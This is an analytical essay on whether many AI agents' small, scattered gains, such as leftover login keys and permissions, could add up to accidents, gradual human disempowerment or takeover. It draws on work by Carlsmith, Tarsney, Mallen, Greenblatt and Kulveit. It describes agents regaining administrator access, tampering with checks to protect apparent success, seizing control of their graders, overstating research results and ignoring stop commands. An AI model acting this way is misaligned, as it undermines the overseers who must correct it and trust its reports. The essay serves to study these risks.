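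## Whether scattered gains could end human control

Login keys that nobody removes can pile up for years without making any one agent powerful. Suppose a thousand agents at a company each keep one permission they should have given up, drawn at random from a hundred kinds. Emptying the company's bank account takes five particular kinds. Together the agents almost certainly hold all five, because the chance that nobody holds a given kind is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000. But no agent can empty the account alone. Five agents with the right permissions would have to find one another, learn what the others hold and work toward the same payment.

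Scattered power does little for the agents that hold it, but it can be very useful to whoever collects it. A thief could collect it alone by breaking into the server where the agents store their keys. So could one agent with a plan and access to that server, much as OpenAI's agents regained administrator access in July with material that others had left behind.

Losing control could mean three things. Agents could cause many accidents, some severe, without anyone gaining from them. People could gradually lose influence over the economy and government, with no single system or group holding what they lost. Or one system, or a group working together, could take control and keep it.

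*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), a research review, describes a related division by Adam Bales. In his terms, AI systems could dominate people by exercising power over them, incapacitate them by undermining their power to get desirable things, or disenfranchise them by playing the key role in determining humanity's future. Disenfranchisement needn't involve violence or poverty. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people could be numerous and prosperous yet permanently disempowered, if they had lost meaningful influence over civilization's direction and had no realistic way to regain it.

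The premises of the aggregation claim matter differently for each outcome.

| Premise | Many accidents | Gradual loss of influence | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristics fire often enough | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Actions lean one way | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
| Gains persist | Not needed | Needed | Needed until somebody uses them |
| Gains combine | Not needed | Not needed in one holder | Needed in one holder or group |
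| Correction lags | Needed only for damage that people can't undo | Needed | Needed |
| The total matters | One severe accident may be enough | Measured against people's remaining influence | Enough to defeat attempts to regain control |

### What a takeover requires

In an essay on when AI systems would seek power, Carlsmith sets out conditions for the kind of power-seeking that takeover scenarios usually assume.

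- Agency: the AI can make plans and compare them, its behavior in the case at hand comes from that planning, it sticks to a plan long enough to carry it out, and it considers plans for taking power.
- Motivation: it cares about some outcome in the world, over a period long enough to gain power and then use it.
- Incentives: taking power looks better to it, all things considered, than the best alternative.

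A context-bound heuristic has no plan or further aim, so it fails most of these conditions. Agents that do plan still fail the time condition in much of their ordinary work. For example, an agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to break into other machines for extra computing power, even if that power would help.

Carlsmith calls it a real possibility that training could make an AI value power for its own sake by reinforcing power-seeking when it was useful. This is close to what Turner proposed, but Carlsmith sets it aside. The case for it would rest on how training forms particular motivations, whereas instrumental convergence is supposed to apply to almost any motivation.

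He illustrates the incentives with an employee who considers hacking her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with $10 million. But she would have to lie and steal, then live in another country under a false identity, and failure could mean arrest. We can put his factors into a simple inequality, although he doesn't assume that an AI would calculate so exactly. She steals if

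$$p\,(A-I)-(1-p)\,F>B$$

where $p$ is her chance of success, $A$ is how much she values the money, $I$ is how much she dislikes what she must do to get it, $F$ is how bad failure would be, and $B$ is the value of simply keeping her job. Suppose $A=10$, $I=2$, $F=6$ and $B=3$. At even odds the left side is 1, so she keeps her job. She would need a 64 percent chance of success to change her mind.

Now suppose a colleague, with no thought of theft, saves the payment system's password in a shared folder for convenience, and this raises her chance to 70 percent. The left side becomes 3.8, and she steals the money.

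Scattered gains could similarly help an AI that does plan. Leftover keys would raise its chance of success, and having several routes would let it avoid the ones it objected to, which would lower $I$.

In the classic takeover scenario, a superintelligent system can take over the world easily and by many routes. Then $p$ is close to 1 and $I$ is close to 0, so the inequality reduces to $A>B$, and even a slight preference for control satisfies it. Carlsmith thinks that much of the classic argument depends on this assumption. Without it, the AI has to weigh the risk of failure and everything else it cares about.

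### Power that is nearly absolute

Christian Tarsney reaches a related conclusion mathematically in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. He measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes, and probability distributions over outcomes, that it can bring about. As in the theorems by Turner and colleagues, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely than not to take an option that offers everything another does and more. But most real choices trade one ability for another, and he proves that no general ranking of options by power can always predict which one such an agent would prefer in those cases.

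His proof uses an example with four possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving a 1/6 chance for each of the others. An agent that is content with anything except one disaster prefers the first option, because ruling out the disaster guarantees a good result, while the second option gives only a 5/6 chance of one. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second option, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3.

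Both agents would be happy with the power to bring about any outcome for certain, and nearly as happy with nearly absolute power. Instrumental convergence therefore predicts behavior better for agents with a good chance of gaining such power. Tarsney adds that instrumental convergence may predict relatively little in a world of many competing powers, where seeking power is risky and rules out other things an agent might want.

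The agents in the aggregation claim are far from absolute power, even if together they hold a thousand stray keys. Tarsney's proofs, like the earlier theorems, assume ideal choosers, and heuristics don't choose ideally.

### Many systems at once

AI systems could take over even if no single system is supremely powerful. Carlsmith describes "global vulnerability conditions", in which people stay in power only because they succeed in restricting what AI systems can do, because the systems choose not to seek power, or both. He thinks development is heading toward such a condition if it leads to superintelligent agents, partly because people would probably rely on powerful AI systems to keep other powerful AI systems in check.

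Those systems could fail together without cooperating. In his example, one company's model goes rogue, people ask another company's model to help stop it, and that model then goes rogue for separate reasons. This is his uncoordinated form of power-seeking, the version of takeover closest to the aggregation claim. He points out that anyone who predicts it has to explain why all the relevant systems go wrong within the same period, since a longer period gives people more time to correct one system before the next one fails.

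The risk depends heavily on whether losses of control overlap in time. Suppose people lose power only if three companies' systems are all out of control at once. If each is out of control for one week a year, at random and independently of the others, the chance that all three are out of control at any given moment is $(1/52)^3$, or about 1 in 140,000. If people take half a year to regain control each time, the chance is 1 in 8. A shared cause, such as a flawed training method that all three companies used, would also raise the chance.

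Coordinated power-seeking needs other explanations. The systems must be able to cooperate, and each must prefer a share of the gains to whatever it could get otherwise, including from a deal with people. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, an earlier version of Carlsmith's argument, calls this an important weak point in the classic arguments, which mostly consider a single AI.

In either form, the systems are still choosing to seek power. Copies of a model that all ignore a stop command during the same outage would meet the timing condition, but they wouldn't then use the opportunity. For separate heuristics to produce a takeover, the agents would have to acquire a longer-term aim, or one agent would have to collect what the others had gained.

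### From looking successful to taking control

An appendix to Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research, written mostly by Alex Mallen, proposes one way agents could acquire a longer-term aim. It argues that the drive to appear successful that Greenblatt described could widen until it led to a takeover.

1. An agent tries to make its current task look successful to whoever grades it.
2. Companies start training agents on real work, partly to fix the poor results that this drive produces. The grade can now depend on events in the company's actual systems, such as whether anybody ever discovers a shortcut.
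3. Training favors agents that protect their apparent success for longer, including by tampering with later checks.
4. Once an agent is capable enough, controlling the people who judge its work becomes the most reliable way to keep their judgment favorable.

The motive stays narrow, but it covers increasingly long periods and more of the world. The later steps would supply the time horizon and the incentive that Carlsmith's conditions require. Those steps depend on training decisions that companies could make differently, and on an agent learning to care about distant results instead of learning to do the work properly. Greenblatt doesn't think that today's behavior reflects coherent misaligned goals or intentional sabotage.

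Mallen develops the argument in Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*. His "fitness-seekers" want to do well by the standards that training selected for, such as a high score on the current task. He considers them notably safer than an AI with one lasting goal because developers can satisfy many of them with few resources, their misbehavior is likely to be noticeable at first, and they are selfish. An instance that cares only about its own score would report another instance for a reward.

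Selfish agents have trouble pooling power, because a thousand agents that each want a high score on a different task have no common goal. Mallen suggests that one ambitious instance could give them one by promising the others high scores after a takeover. Scores are easy to give, so the others might believe the promise as long as the takeover looked likely to succeed. A long-term aim could also spread through shared memory. Or the agents could become so capable that taking control was safer for them than trusting people to keep rewarding them.

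He is somewhat skeptical that wanting a reward on one task would lead directly to taking over the world, and he isn't sure that systems capable of a takeover would still be fitness-seekers. He calls the analysis inherently speculative.

Another of his mechanisms doesn't require agents to want control, and it fits the aggregation claim better. If agents try to do well only where somebody might check, their research on AI safety could look sound without being sound. Each overstatement might be minor, but all of them would make the work look better than it is. People would then trust safeguards that don't work. These habits would make people less able to correct the agents, even though the agents would gain no power from them.

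Greenblatt has seen a mild version of this in his own work. AI reviewers sometimes accepted other agents' misleading write-ups, occasionally even when he had told them to look for the exact kind of cheating involved. But reviewers told to look for a particular kind of cheating usually found it, so the problem is worst when nobody knows what to look for.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control even if no AI system sought power. In their view, economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people's work and thought to function. A company that needs customers and staff, for example, has to give people something they want. In the United States, consumer spending makes up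 about 70 percent of national output, and workers have received about 60 percent of that output for over a century.

If AI systems could do nearly all work better and more cheaply than people, that dependence would disappear. Firms that kept people in charge of decisions would lose to firms that didn't. People would have less reason to learn skills that machines were about to take over, which would speed up the change. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. The companies could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and the new laws could make them richer still.

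Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of this loss. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off through investments or government payments but have less and less say over what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford food, land and energy because AI systems outbid them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions wouldn't be enough to prevent disempowerment, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

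*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, doubts that everyone would lose out. Wages might end, but people would still own the capital. If AI systems earned nothing, all income would go to human owners. If they did earn wages, competition among easily copied systems might push wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax the rest. A small group of people would likely become very powerful. The notes estimate that all humans losing power, even though developers have solved the technical problem of alignment, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

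But people can own capital without directing it. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI labor to be too fast, large and complex for people to oversee closely, so an owner could collect dividends from a business that no human understands. That would be relative disempowerment, and the objection about capital doesn't rule it out.

The notes also argue that a slow change leaves time to respond, with help from AI systems that would be very good at research. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. A society that became poorer or less stable along the way might not be able to sustain that progress.

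The critics come close to the aggregation claim on one point. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* grants that many AI systems, each seeking a little power without coordinating, could lead to human disempowerment, and says that researchers have studied it too little.

### What heuristics add to gradual loss

In this account, people hand over most of the control voluntarily. A company that lets an agent run its purchasing gives it far more than the agent could gain by keeping an old password. An agent can also gain access without people losing influence. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering pizza who would all go along with whatever any one of them suggested. Each friend has complete power over the order without reducing anyone else's. An agent's access reduces people's influence only when the agent, or somebody using it, acts against their wishes and they can't overrule it.

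Heuristics could still make delegation harder to reverse. Suppose that each year people hand over a fraction $d$ of the decisions they still make and take back a fraction $r$ of those that AI systems make. The share of decisions made by AI then settles at

$$\frac{d}{d+r}$$

If both fractions are 5 percent, the share settles at half. If agents' unrequested gains raised $d$ by a tenth, to 5.5 percent, the share would settle at 52 percent. If $d$ stayed at 5 percent but people took back only 0.5 percent a year, it would settle at 91 percent.

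So small gains matter much more if they reduce what people take back. An agent's undocumented keys and jobs, and other teams' reliance on them, could make its access harder to withdraw, as with the sales team that would lose its morning report. Nobody has measured how often such dependence stops an organization from withdrawing an agent's access, and 0.5 percent is only an illustration. People could also reduce $d$ whenever they chose, as long as competitors didn't punish them for it.

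### Accidents without a plan

A system without a consistent goal can still cause severe harm if it has enough skill to carry out a harmful action and access to something important. The inconsistency that Hägele and colleagues measured makes a takeover seem less likely, but it is little evidence of how much damage one error could do. OpenAI's long-running model used a command that tried to end every process it could reach, which would have been much more serious on a machine that controlled a power grid.

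Accidents are easier to reverse than takeovers because no agent defends the result. An agent that deletes a database by mistake has no reason to stop the database's owners from restoring a copy. Accidents could therefore end human control only if they destroyed the means of recovery or came faster than people could recover from them.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how smaller disruptions might do this by gradually weakening a society's resilience until one critical event triggered a catastrophe. The danger would depend on how the disruptions were spread out as well as on how many there were.

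Suppose 500 power companies use the same model, and its mistakes cause an average of five major outages a year. If the outages are independent, there will almost never be more than 15 in a year, and neighboring companies can lend repair crews. But the average would be the same if there were no outages for 99 years and then all 500 companies failed together in the next, with no crews to spare. Sharing one model makes simultaneous failures more likely.

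### The most the claim can support

The aggregation claim needs the fewest assumptions when it is about accidents. Across enough runs with sensitive access, unplanned actions will probably cause severe damage now and then, even if agents give up as much power as they gain. But this version of the claim is mostly about industrial safety and has little to do with accumulating power.

The defensible claim about gradual loss of control is that acquisitive habits make delegation harder to undo. These habits would add to a change that people were already making for commercial reasons, and would probably not be its main cause. To test this, researchers would need to track how often organizations try to take back work or access from agents, and how often they fail.

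Many context-bound heuristics could add up to a takeover only if some AI or person, perhaps just one, has a unified drive for control and plans to get it. Scattered gains can give that AI or person more routes to control and better odds of success, and habits of overstating results can keep people from noticing.
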